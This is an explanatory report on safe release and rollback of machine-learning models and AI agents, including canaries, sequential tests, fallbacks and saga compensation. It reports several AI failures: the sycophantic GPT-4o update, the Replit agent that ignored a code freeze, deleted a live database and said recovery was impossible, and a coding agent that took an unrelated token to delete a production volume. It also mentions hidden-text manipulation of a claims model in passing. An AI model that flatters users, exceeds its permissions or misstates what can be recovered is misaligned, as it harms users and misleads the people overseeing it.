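Replaying past cases through a new version takes little enough effort to do often. *PDx* (2025) describes a digital lending system in which newly trained models and the current one score the same recent cases every month, and the best performer goes into service. But if a claim was wrongly refused and nobody has reversed the decision, the refusal still looks correct in the records. When the new version pays that claim in a replay, the agency may count a correct decision as a mistake.

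A shadow run tests B under live conditions. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that copied live requests have real batch sizes and prompt lengths, unlike a fixed set of test cases. The shadow run can also expose faulty data. A and B disagreed on 400 of the 10,000 test claims, so if they disagree on 900 a day in the shadow run, B may be receiving different inputs. As in a replay, B needs stand-in tools so that it doesn't send its own letters.

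Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* reports that over 75% of the company's critical online uses of machine learning include shadow tests. Hospitals call these tests silent trials. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an evaluation in Britain's National Health Service in which radiologists and clinicians could not see the software's outputs. The researchers reviewed the outputs afterwards and used the findings to choose settings and prepare a safety case. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance for silent trials and wide variation in how researchers describe and report them.

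A shadow run doesn't show how people would respond to the new version's decisions, because those decisions don't take effect. If the new version, B, would refuse a claim that the live version, A, pays, the claimant gets her money and has no reason to appeal or send more evidence. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials for studying a model's behaviour and prospective trials, which are expensive, for establishing whether patients do better.

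The problem is worse for agents. A shadow agent, like a replayed one, may take a step the live agent never took, and then nobody knows what response that step would have got.

### Canary releases and gradual expansion

A canary release works best as a controlled experiment, in which the agency assigns claims at random to A or B and compares the results over the same period. Comparing B's results in December with A's in November would mix the effect of the model with that of the season. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that canary methods come from ordinary software, and that researchers have done little formal work on using them for models whose data keep changing. If engineers trained the new model on the changed data, the change may also have corrupted that model.

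Testing an update on live traffic reveals only the problems that the test measures. Uber's platform first gives a new model a small share of traffic, and automatically restores the last good version if error rates, response times or processor use pass set limits. Limits on response times and processor use catch overloaded servers but not wrongful refusals, which take no longer to compute than correct ones.

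OpenAI had a failure of this kind in April 2025, when an update made its GPT-4o model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that offline evaluations generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the fault was clear. Users' approval was a poor test for sycophancy because the faulty model pleased them. Few complaints would likewise be weak evidence that a claims model works, since a model that paid every claim would also get very few.

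If the canary goes well, the new model's share of traffic rises. *Harbormaster* (2026), a system that looks for unusual behaviour by ships, uses steps of 5%, 25%, 50% and 100%, and a serious alert at any step returns all traffic to the old model. These steps have not been tested live, because the service could run only one model at a time. The results come from synthetic drills.

Expanding the release in steps reveals problems caused by volume. Suppose B, once fully released, would refuse 100 more claims a day than A, and a fifth of those people would appeal. The canary would add only one appeal a day, but full release would add 20, which could overwhelm a small appeals office.

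### Two environments and a switch

In a *blue-green* release, the operator keeps two complete copies of the system. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) explains that one copy serves live traffic while engineers prepare the other, and a switch moves traffic between them. This suits a system with many parts, because engineers can test the new configuration as a whole before any claim reaches it. They can also switch back almost instantly.

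A simple switch exposes all 10,000 daily claims to the new environment, B, at once, so the agency should first send 5% of them there. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises full deployment only after the operator has tested both monitoring and rollback. Switching back to A also doesn't restore data, so if the two environments share a database, everything B has written stays there.

### How long a canary takes to reveal a grave error

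Suppose B makes a grave error, such as stopping the payments of someone in hospital, in 1 claim in 1,000. By the earlier formula for intermittent faults, the chance of at least one such error reaches 95% at 2,995 claims. The canary takes six days to decide that many.

But an error can go unnoticed. Suppose the agency learns of these errors only through appeals, a fifth of the victims appeal, and each appeal takes 30 days to surface. Only 1 claim in 5,000 then leads to an appeal, and the agency must process 14,978 claims to have a 95% chance of receiving at least one appeal.

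| | 5% canary | Full release |
|---|---:|---:|
| Days to decide 14,978 claims | 30 | 1.5 |
| Days until the appeal surfaces | 30 | 30 |
| Total days | 60 | about 32 |
| People harmed by then | about 30 | about 315 |

The canary release takes nearly twice as long but harms about a tenth as many people. If it lasted only a week, it would end before any appeals surfaced, and the agency might wrongly conclude from their absence that the update worked.

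The agency can reduce the harm further by sending no new claims to B after day 30 while it waits for appeals. About 15 people are then harmed instead of 30. Alternatively, staff could re-examine 100 randomly chosen decisions by B every day. If they always recognise the error, they have a 95% chance of finding a case of it within 30 days, without waiting for an appeal.

Reviewing the shadow run may be even better. If A never makes this error, the ten that B would make in a day are all among the 400 claims on which the models disagree. Staff who checked 119 of those claims at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the errors, without anyone losing a payment. The review only catches errors that an official can recognise from the file.

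### One error does not show a rise

Finding one grave error shows that B can make it, but not that B makes it more often than A. If A made the same error in 1 of every 2,000 claims, it would have a 78% chance of making it at least once in 2,995 claims.

The agency needs far more claims to show that the rate has doubled. In 20,000 claims, or 40 days of the canary, we would expect 10 errors at A's rate and 20 at B's. The agency could treat 16 or more errors as evidence of a rise. Chance would produce that many just under 5% of the time if B were no worse than A, and the agency would catch a doubled rate 84% of the time.

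Even common outcomes need large samples. In an older article on automated rollouts, Uber calculated that, for a measure averaging around 0.8, it needed about 18,000 users across the two groups to rule out a decline of more than 3% with 90% confidence. Collecting a large enough sample takes longer for small groups of claimants. If recent movers with irregular pay make 5% of claims, the canary includes only 25 of them a day.

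### Checking the results every day

The threshold of 16 errors is valid only for a single check after 20,000 claims. Staff who think B may be harming people won't wait 40 days to check, and each extra check increases the risk of a false alarm. With a standard test that has a 5% false alarm rate, ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%, and twenty raise it to about 25%. The increase would be greater if each check used entirely new data.

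*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how developers at Netflix repeatedly ran tests that were valid only if run once, because they wanted to catch faulty releases early. A *sequential test* solves this problem by keeping the overall false alarm rate below a fixed limit, however often anyone checks.

A simple version keeps a running score that starts at 1. To look for a rise from 1 error in 2,000 claims to 1 in 1,000, the software doubles the score after each error, because an error is twice as likely at the higher rate. After each claim without one, it multiplies the score by 0.999/0.9995, which lowers it slightly. If the true rate is still 1 in 2,000, the average multiplier is

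0.0005 × 2 + 0.9995 × (0.999/0.9995) = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow on average. A mathematical result called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of its ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The agency can check after every claim and stop the canary as soon as the score reaches 20.

Five errors in the first 500 claims would raise the score to about 25, so the agency could stop on the first day. Being able to stop early means that more errors are needed to stop later. After 20,000 claims, the score reaches 20 only if there have been 19 errors, compared with 16 for the single check.

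*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops more general sequential tests for counts of events such as errors and failures. Lindon and colleagues compare the whole spread of a measurement, because a new version of Netflix's software might leave the average wait for a film unchanged while more viewers wait a very long time. They also add a rule for stopping when any remaining difference is too small to matter, since the test of a good release could otherwise run indefinitely.

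### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Statistics can't help with outcomes that nobody observes. When a payment firm blocks a payment, no customer can later dispute it, so the firm may never learn whether it was fraudulent. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) describes how Ant International, a payments company, dealt with this problem when it tested a learned fraud model on payments to small and medium-sized merchants.

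From 8 June to 2 August 2026, the new model and two others scored live payments without intervening. Fraudulent payments could therefore go through and lead to *chargebacks*, which return the money after a dispute. The 0.5% of payments that the new model scored highest included 29.79% of the risky transactions, compared with 7.39% for an older production model. Collecting these results presumably meant letting through some fraud that the models could have stopped.

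From 3 August to 14 October, each model made real decisions on its own random share of payments. The chargeback rate was 28% lower under the new model than under the older one, with a 95% interval of 11% to 42%. Both models were limited to intervening on 0.5% of payments, so the new one couldn't lower the rate just by intervening more often.

The delays were longer than in the agency example. For payments made in April and May, 64% of the chargebacks recorded by late October had arrived within 30 days, and 95% within 92 days. The company had followed payments in the second stage for only 11 to 83 days, so the 28% could still change.

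An operator can't close this gap by studying old outcomes more carefully. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves that the outcomes known so far put no limit on the current error rate unless the operator assumes something about the missing ones. The records to date could be identical whether every pending automated decision is right or every one is wrong.

Deng's remedy is to check a random sample of decisions and set in advance an allowance for how quickly the error rate might change. In simulated audits on three financial crime datasets, with that allowance set at zero, the method automated between 67% and 84% of decisions. People still reviewed between 24% and 46% of cases, including some of the automated ones. Checking too few decisions delayed automation, but additional checks eventually used up the staff time that automation was meant to save.

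### Claims that are open when the version changes

Many claims take several steps. Suppose the old version of the system asks a claimant for three payslips, and she sends them two weeks later, when the new version is in service. The new version might require a bank statement instead, or misread a note that the old version left in the file.

To avoid this, the agency can *pin* each claim to one version. It stores the version identifier when the claim opens and sends every later step to that version until the claim closes. Only new claims go to B. The agency therefore has to keep old versions running. If claims can stay open for 90 days and the agency releases a new version every 30 days, it may have four versions in service at once, and staff have to monitor all of them.

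Pinning should have exceptions. If A wrongly refuses recent movers, the agency should transfer their open claims to B or to an official, and restart the assessment from the original documents so that A's intermediate conclusions don't carry over. A change in the law during a claim may also require a transfer.

The Claude Code caching bug of March 2026 affected only sessions that users had left idle and then resumed, so it damaged work in progress. Anthropic says the change that caused it passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by its own staff. A separate change to how the program displayed the model's reasoning hid the bug in most sessions.

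The agency's tests should therefore include half-finished claims that A opened and B has to continue. For any change that might make the model less capable, Anthropic now plans broader evaluations, gradual rollouts and *soak periods*, in which the change stays in limited use for a while before wider release.

### People who apply again

If the agency assigns each application to a model at random, a refused claimant who reapplies may be assessed by the other model. With a 5% canary, someone who applies three times has a 14% chance of being assessed by B at least once. This skews the comparison, because B's cases then include people A has already refused. It also favours claimants who keep reapplying until they get the more lenient model.

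Fraudsters keep trying after a rejection. *TRIDENT-Seq* traces one payer who changed card after the first rejection, changed both card and device after the second rejection, and succeeded on the third attempt, 120 seconds after the first. The paper describes assigning transactions rather than customers to the three models, so a retry may have gone to a different model.

Assigning people is better. The software can turn each claimant's identity number into a fixed number from 0 to 99 and send everyone below 5 to B. When the share rises to 25%, it sends everyone below 25 to B, so nobody moves back to A during the expansion. However, if B wrongly refuses someone who then applies again, the new application will also go to B and probably get the same answer. During the canary, an official should decide repeat applications from people B has refused.

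### Data that both versions must read

While both models are in service, each may need to read what the other has written. Suppose B divides income into wages and benefits, while A expects one total. The agency can make the change in steps:

1. Add the two new fields and keep the old one.
2. Make both versions fill in the total, and make A ignore the fields it doesn't know.
3. Move claims to B, which reads the new fields.
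4. Delete the old field only when no open claim and no planned rollback needs it.

A field's meaning can change even when its format stays the same. A score of 0.8 from model B may represent a different risk than the same score from model A, so other software that acts on scores needs a record of which model produced them. Missing values cause a similar problem. Uber requires its teams to mark them consistently, without placeholder numbers, and to treat them the same way in training and in service.

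The two versions are harder to keep separate when the agent keeps notes. If B writes "claimant is unreliable" in a shared file, A may refuse that claimant's next claim because of it. The canary would then affect people outside the 5%, and the comparison would understate the harm, because some errors caused by B would be counted in A's results. Labelling each note with its version lets staff find B's notes later, but only separate storage keeps A from reading them during the test.

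### Giving like cases different models

During a canary, two people with identical claims can get different decisions because of a number derived from their identity numbers. If the proportions from the earlier test hold, B decides about 20 of the 500 canary claims differently from A each day, correcting 12 or 13 of A's errors and making 7 or 8 negative flips. Outside the canary, A still makes about 237 errors a day that B would have avoided.

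Full release would also treat like cases differently, since version A would decide Monday's applications and version B would decide Tuesday's. Random assignment at least avoids putting the risk on a chosen group, whereas a trial in one poor district would put it on the people there. But the people in the canary group haven't agreed to take part, and a wrongful refusal may leave them unable to pay their rent.

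The agency can remove most of this unfairness with little extra work by having A also decide the canary claims in the background. An official can then settle the 20 daily disagreements before anyone loses a payment. A claimant would lose a payment only if both models or an official refused her claim. The agency would learn less about how people respond to refusals that B makes alone, but it could still see how they respond to B's letters and requests for documents.

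## Returning to an earlier version of a model

Suppose the canary revealed no problems and model B now decides all 10,000 claims a day. Then the appeals office starts seeing refusals that make no sense, and someone proposes putting model A back. The switch may take seconds if the agency has prepared for it, but an unprepared attempt can make the fault worse.

### The rollback procedure

1. *Trigger.* Before releasing B, the agency writes down what will start a rollback, such as refusals 50% above the usual number for that hour, or ten successful appeals from one group in a week.
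2. *Authority.* A named person, with a deputy for nights and weekends, can order the rollback without calling a meeting.
3. *Containment.* The agency stops B's decisions from taking effect or switches to a fallback.
4. *Restoration.* Engineers bring back the last configuration known to work.
5. *Checking.* Before A decides live claims, engineers replay a few hundred decisions from its last week in service. If the results differ from the records by more than A's usual variation, part of the configuration is probably still new.
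6. *Marking.* Staff note which decisions the faulty configuration made, so that the agency can correct them later.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker whose software, which had no learned model, sent customers' orders to stock exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how a faulty release cost the firm over $460 million. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

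Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller ones. An old feature called Power Peg counted the shares traded and stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the program. After that change, Power Peg would no longer stop when a customer's order was filled, but Knight didn't retest it.

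In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the order marker, or flag, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and no rule required a second person to check the work.

From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Seven servers then handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg, which sent orders without stopping.

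Staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Flagged orders were still arriving, so those servers began to run Power Peg as well.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in the other 74. It eventually lost roughly $10 million for each minute of trading. Other investors also got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges.

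The old software had been harmless for years only because nothing switched Power Peg on. Removing the new code restored the old software, but the flagged orders that switched Power Peg on kept coming. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the trading, but Knight had no procedure for when to do this.

### What has to be restored together

For the claims agency, going back to model A means restoring at least eight things.

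| Part | What can happen if B's version stays in place |
|---|---|
| Weights | B is still making the decisions |
| Prompts | A misreads instructions that engineers wrote for B |
| Thresholds | A refuses too many or too few claims, because its scores mean something different |
| Feature definitions | A receives an input, such as income, in a form it wasn't trained on |
| Retrieval index | A's search finds the wrong documents, because engineers built the index for B's search model |
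| Caches | The system reuses answers that B has already calculated |
| Tool versions | A sends requests in a format that the tools no longer accept |
| Stored memory | A acts on notes that B left behind |

Storing the whole set under one identifier is safest, because nobody then has to look up eight version numbers in an emergency. Facts and laws have to stay current, though. If the income limit changed on 1 July, restoring everything from June would bring back the old limit. The agency must also keep new claims, corrected records and the results of appeals.

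Restoring a file may not be enough if another program keeps replacing it. Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries traffic for many websites, describes an outage that began with such a file. A learned model scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot, and some customers have rules that automatically block requests based on the score. The model reads its list of input features from a file that a database query regenerates every five minutes. On 18 November 2025, a change to the database's permissions filled the file with duplicates, taking it from its usual 60 or so features to more than the limit of 200.

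The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed, and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave all traffic a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked real people. Wrong scores can be harder to notice than a crash because they can look like ordinary decisions.

An automated test detected the problem within three minutes of the first errors at 11:28, but engineers did not focus on restoring an older version of the file until 13:37, about two hours later. At first they suspected an attack, partly because the service kept recovering and failing again. This happened because the database was partway through an update, so each new file could be good or bad. At 14:24 they stopped the system from automatically producing new files, and by 14:30 they had put an older one into service. If they had only swapped the file, the next faulty one could have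 overwritten it within minutes. A backlog of login attempts then overwhelmed the control panel until about 15:30.

Because the files alternated, clock times are a poor way to mark faulty decisions. Marking every decision between 11:28 and 14:30 would include some made with a good file. A version identifier in each decision record avoids this.

Three months later, Cloudflare had another outage, this time not involving a learned model. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that a new cleanup task was supposed to delete only the blocks of customers' internet addresses that were awaiting removal, but a bug made its query return every block. The task ran for 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it, and by then about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks had gone offline.

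Stopping the task did not bring them back. About 800 returned after roughly another hour and a half, some because customers reconnected them themselves. The other 300 had also lost settings that linked them to Cloudflare's services, and engineers finished restoring them more than four hours after stopping the task. Recovery was difficult partly because one database held both the settings customers had chosen and the network's working state. Cloudflare plans to save snapshots of the working state, which engineers could restore without changing customers' settings.

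### When the old version no longer fits

Suppose the newer version, B, stores weekly incomes in a field that the earlier version, A, uses for monthly ones. After a rollback, A would read 600 a week as 600 a month and pay benefits to someone whose income is over the limit. Engineers have to convert such data before restoring A. The longer B runs, the more data there is to convert, and eventually it is safer to repair B than to go back.

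An agency that rents a model can return only to versions the provider still offers. Providers regularly retire old models, and the agency can't restore one from saved prompts and thresholds without the weights. The agency can negotiate a notice period, but it also needs a tested alternative, such as a model from another supplier or one whose weights it holds itself.

A provider may have to withdraw a model without notice. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the order arrived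 at 5:21 pm and did not affect its other models.

Access returned on 1 July, 19 days later. An agency that relied on Fable 5 to process 10,000 claims a day and had no alternative would have built up a backlog of 190,000 claims. UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* reports that the restored models had new safety measures and different access rules. Customers therefore needed to test them again, even though the names had not changed.

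The old version may also have a known defect. If the agency replaced A because it treated recent movers unfairly, or because claimants could manipulate its decisions with hidden text in a document, restoring A would expose people to a fault the agency already knows about. Engineers could patch A first, but the patched version would be a new configuration that needs its own tests.

People may have adapted to the new version too. As with an upgrade, claimants who sent the documents B asked for may have incomplete files under A. Even a change that users dislike may have solved a problem for some of them. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026 because long periods of reasoning had made the program appear frozen. When Anthropic reversed the change 34 days later, it accepted longer waits in exchange for better answers.

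### Choosing a fallback

The agency needs some way to handle claims until it has restored a working version.

| Fallback | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | Handles the full volume | Brings back A's errors, about 500 a day |
| Simple rules | Staff can read and check them | Only suitable for clear cases |
| Human queue | Can deal with unusual cases | Staff may manage only 400 claims a day |
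| No decision | Makes no new wrong decisions | People wait, possibly without money |

While the system is making no decisions, the agency can *fail open*, letting existing payments continue until the system is back, or *fail closed*, holding payments until someone approves them. It could fail open for people already receiving benefits and closed for new applicants, although a new applicant with no savings may need an emergency payment.

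Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes the company's current order of fallbacks. Its systems use the last working configuration if they can. If they can't, each system fails open or closed, depending on whether a reduced service is better than none. The bot detector fails open, so some bots may get through but real visitors can still reach the websites. The detector's last working configuration soon goes out of date, because Cloudflare updates the detector every few minutes to keep up with new bots.

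A queue for human review is most likely to fail when many cases enter it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send requests for human confirmation before driving on. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests arrived faster than the company could answer them. Some of the delays added to the congestion. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) describes cars that froze and caused traffic jams.

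Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Waymo eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Stopping is not automatically safe, because a car stopped in traffic is an obstacle. Some stopped cars had been blocking others, and Stanford CIS, a law centre at Stanford University, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first.

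Pausing benefit decisions also does harm, which the agency can compare with the harm of letting B continue. Suppose B's fault makes it wrongly refuse 5% of valid claims, and each person wrongly refused waits 60 days for a successful appeal. That averages three days without money per valid claim. If the agency instead pauses for d days and clears the backlog immediately afterwards, people who apply during the pause wait d/2 days on average. The pause therefore causes fewer days without money if it lasts less than six days.

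The distribution of the delay matters as well as the total. A ten-day pause delays each applicant by five days on average, while the fault delays one in 20 by two months. An agency could reasonably prefer the pause, because far more people can manage for five days than for 60. But backlogs rarely clear at once. If 10,000 claims arrive each day, a three-day pause leaves 30,000 waiting, and a system that can process 12,000 a day needs 15 days to catch up.

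### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 even though the judgments of some of its expert testers conflicted with its measurements. ChatGPT, the chatbot that used the model, gives advice rather than binding decisions, but a claims agency could face the same conflict.

The update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment is that together these changes weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping the model from flattering people.

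Users had reacted favourably in an *A/B test*, which compares two versions on different groups of people. Some expert testers had doubts, and some were mainly concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no release test for it. The company therefore had only the testers' impressions to weigh against good scores and satisfied users, and it chose to go ahead with the release.

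Late on Sunday 27 April, two days after finishing the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. This was a useful stopgap because OpenAI could do it quickly, without replacing the model. On Monday 28 April, the company began returning all users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

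OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The rollback did not change the advice some of them had already received. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) cites a Reddit user's claim that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B results looked good. It would also add a test for sycophancy, improve its other evaluations, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. Finally, it promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations, which it had not done this time because it expected the changes to be subtle.

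### Automatic triggers and human judgment

At Knight, losses grew faster than staff could diagnose the problem. The firm's main risk monitor sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits it was supposed to help enforce, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the orders when the account exceeded that limit. The SEC points out that Knight also had no control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. An automatic stop based on either measure could have prevented most of the loss.

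But an automatic rollback might have repeated the staff's mistake and removed the new code from all seven working servers. Software can safely stop a system in more situations than it can safely restore an earlier version, because the earlier version may no longer be safe.

Automatic rollback works best when a fault is sudden and easy to measure, and engineers have tested the rollback process. Before its 2025 outages, Cloudflare could automatically reverse a faulty software release, but configuration changes reached the whole network within seconds and had no such protection. It has since extended gradual release and automatic rollback to most configuration changes. The company also practises manual rollback. Its engineers had relied on Cloudflare's own security products to reach their repair tools, so an outage could have locked them out. They built backup access to 18 important services,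 and more than 200 staff took part in a drill in April 2026.

Automatic triggers are much less useful when the measurements miss the fault. GPT-4o's A/B results looked good, and Anthropic's tests did not at first reproduce the problems in Claude Code. People noticed the problems in both cases, although OpenAI did not act on its testers' doubts. So written triggers can include human reports. The agency could, for example, require a pause if three officials independently report the same kind of error.

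There is little direct evidence about which approach works better. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* cites interviews showing that engineers routinely revert bad releases, but says that such studies neither define when to revert nor test different policies under controlled conditions.

If the agency monitors 20 independent measures and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, then each day there is an 18% chance of at least one. That would be intolerable if every alarm led to the model being replaced, but it is more manageable if an alarm only holds new refusals for an hour while payments continue and an official looks at the cases. The agency could let any senior official order such a hold, but let only the named person decide to restore A.

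Finally, a trigger has to specify which version to compare the new one with. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in ChatGPT's free service, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, but fewer than the August model. Its score on one set of health questions also fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. A rule based on factual errors would have triggered a rollback if it compared the new version with the 7 October version, but not if it used the August model.

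## Undoing actions taken by AI agents

Restoring model A stops model B from making new mistakes, but it doesn't take back the letters and payments B has already sent. The problem is bigger when the system is an agent, which acts through software tools. Its language model writes a request, such as "refund order 8812". Ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step. One task can take dozens of steps across several companies' systems. If the agent goes wrong at step 30, someone has to work out what to do about the 29 steps already taken.

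### What a database can undo by itself

Databases solved a smaller version of this problem decades ago. A *transaction* is a group of changes that either all take effect or all have no effect. When a bank moves 100 from one account to another, the database records the changes in a log. If the machine crashes after taking the 100 out of the first account, the database reads the log when it restarts and puts the money back. Other users never see the half-finished transfer.

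A database can guarantee rollback only for its own records. It can restore an old balance, but it can't unsend an email or recall a delivery van. Several databases can commit a transaction together, but they may have to lock the records involved until all of them have responded. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, note that long transactions of this kind can slow a system badly or force other transactions to roll back too. An airline won't lock its seats for the minutes or days that an agent's task may take.

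### Sagas and what they leave behind

In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga* for long tasks. As Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, summarise it, the designer breaks the task into small transactions and gives each a compensating action. If step j fails, the system runs

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

where Tᵢ is a step and Cᵢ is the action that compensates for it.

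Suppose an agent handles an order for a heater that costs 300. It reserves the last one in the warehouse, charges the customer's card, and emails her that the heater is on its way. Then it tries to ship the heater, and the courier refuses because it doesn't deliver to her island. The agent works backwards:

| Step | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Ship (failed) | None | Nothing, if the courier really has no booking |
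| 3. Notify the customer | Send a correction | She may already have given away her old heater |
| 2. Charge 300 | Refund 300 | The shop loses a card fee of 9, and she waits five days for her money |
| 1. Reserve the heater | Release it | Another buyer saw "sold out" and went elsewhere |

Three people are still worse off even though every compensating action worked, because each step in a saga takes effect immediately and other people can act on it before the system reverses it. A database transaction would have hidden the reservation until the whole order was complete.

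The agent also needs to confirm that step 4 failed. If the courier's system simply didn't respond, the heater may already be on a van, and a refund would give it away. Compensating actions can also fail, for example when the customer has closed the card account. The software should then retry a few times and, if that doesn't work, pass the case to a person.

The shop could have avoided most of this damage by changing the order of the steps. If the agent had put a hold on the card instead of charging it, and had booked the courier before sending the email, the failure would have left only a brief hold and reservation. It makes sense to put the steps that are hardest to undo last.

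### Three classes of action

| Class | Example | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Changing a setting whose old value is on record | Restore the old value |
| Compensable with a remainder | Booking a flight that has a cancellation fee | Compensate, and cover the fee |
| Irreversible | Sending a claimant's medical file to her employer | Check before acting |

An action can move from one class to another, as when a booking is free to cancel for 24 hours and expensive to cancel afterwards. Designers can also move an action deliberately. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repair faults in cloud computing services. When an agent tries to delete a file, the software moves the file to a backup area instead, so that someone can restore it.

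Irreversible actions need safeguards before they take effect. One method is *staging*, in which the agent prepares the message or payment and the software holds it until the rest of the task has succeeded. Another is a fixed delay before each action. Suppose a fault makes an agent write 40 wrong letters an hour and staff notice after three hours. A two-hour delay would reduce the number of people who get a wrong letter from 120 to 40, because staff could cancel the other 80.

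The third method is approval by a person, which means the agent no longer makes a binding decision. This works badly if the agent asks 300 times a day, because people stop reading the requests, or if the requests are vague. A person might approve "Clean up the workspace" without realising that it deletes 4,000 files. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) requires each approval to cover one specific action, one destination and a limited time. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) argues that a control system needs more responses than "allow" and "deny", and adds options such as pausing an action, narrowing the agent's permissions or passing the case to a person. Tallam has tested the core of this design but not a full system with a live agent.

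### Two deleted databases

Deleting data is reversible only if a copy survives somewhere the deletion doesn't reach. Two well-known cases turned on this.

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. By his account, it held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had told the agent in text to observe a code freeze, but nothing in the software enforced it. The agent was working with the live database and had permission to delete from it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and said the company kept backups and was separating development databases from live ones. Lemkin recovered the data with Replit's rollback feature. He says the agent had first told him this was impossible.

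The second case, in April 2026, involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Most of the details come from its founder, Jer Crane. He reported that a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit a login problem while working in a test environment. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held PocketOS's live database at its hosting company, Railway. According to Crane, the deletion took one request and nine seconds. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to far more.

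Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so deleting the volume also deleted them. Crane said his newest separate copy was about three months old. Railway later recovered the data. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the agent had used an old type of request that lacked the delay Railway applied to deletions elsewhere, and that the company had since added the delay to that request.

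An undo function would not have helped an agent that hadn't detected its mistake. Narrower permissions would have stopped the deletion in both cases, regardless of the model's output. Such failures have also happened elsewhere. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) cites a study that examined 16,586 reported issues and confirmed 547 safety failures by coding agents, 326 of them of high or critical severity. More than 65% happened during bug fixing or setup. These figures don't give a failure rate, because nobody reports the tasks that go well.

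### Who writes the compensating action

In an ordinary saga, a programmer writes the compensating actions in advance. This is harder for an agent because it chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can list every possible sequence beforehand. Researchers disagree about who should write the compensating actions instead.

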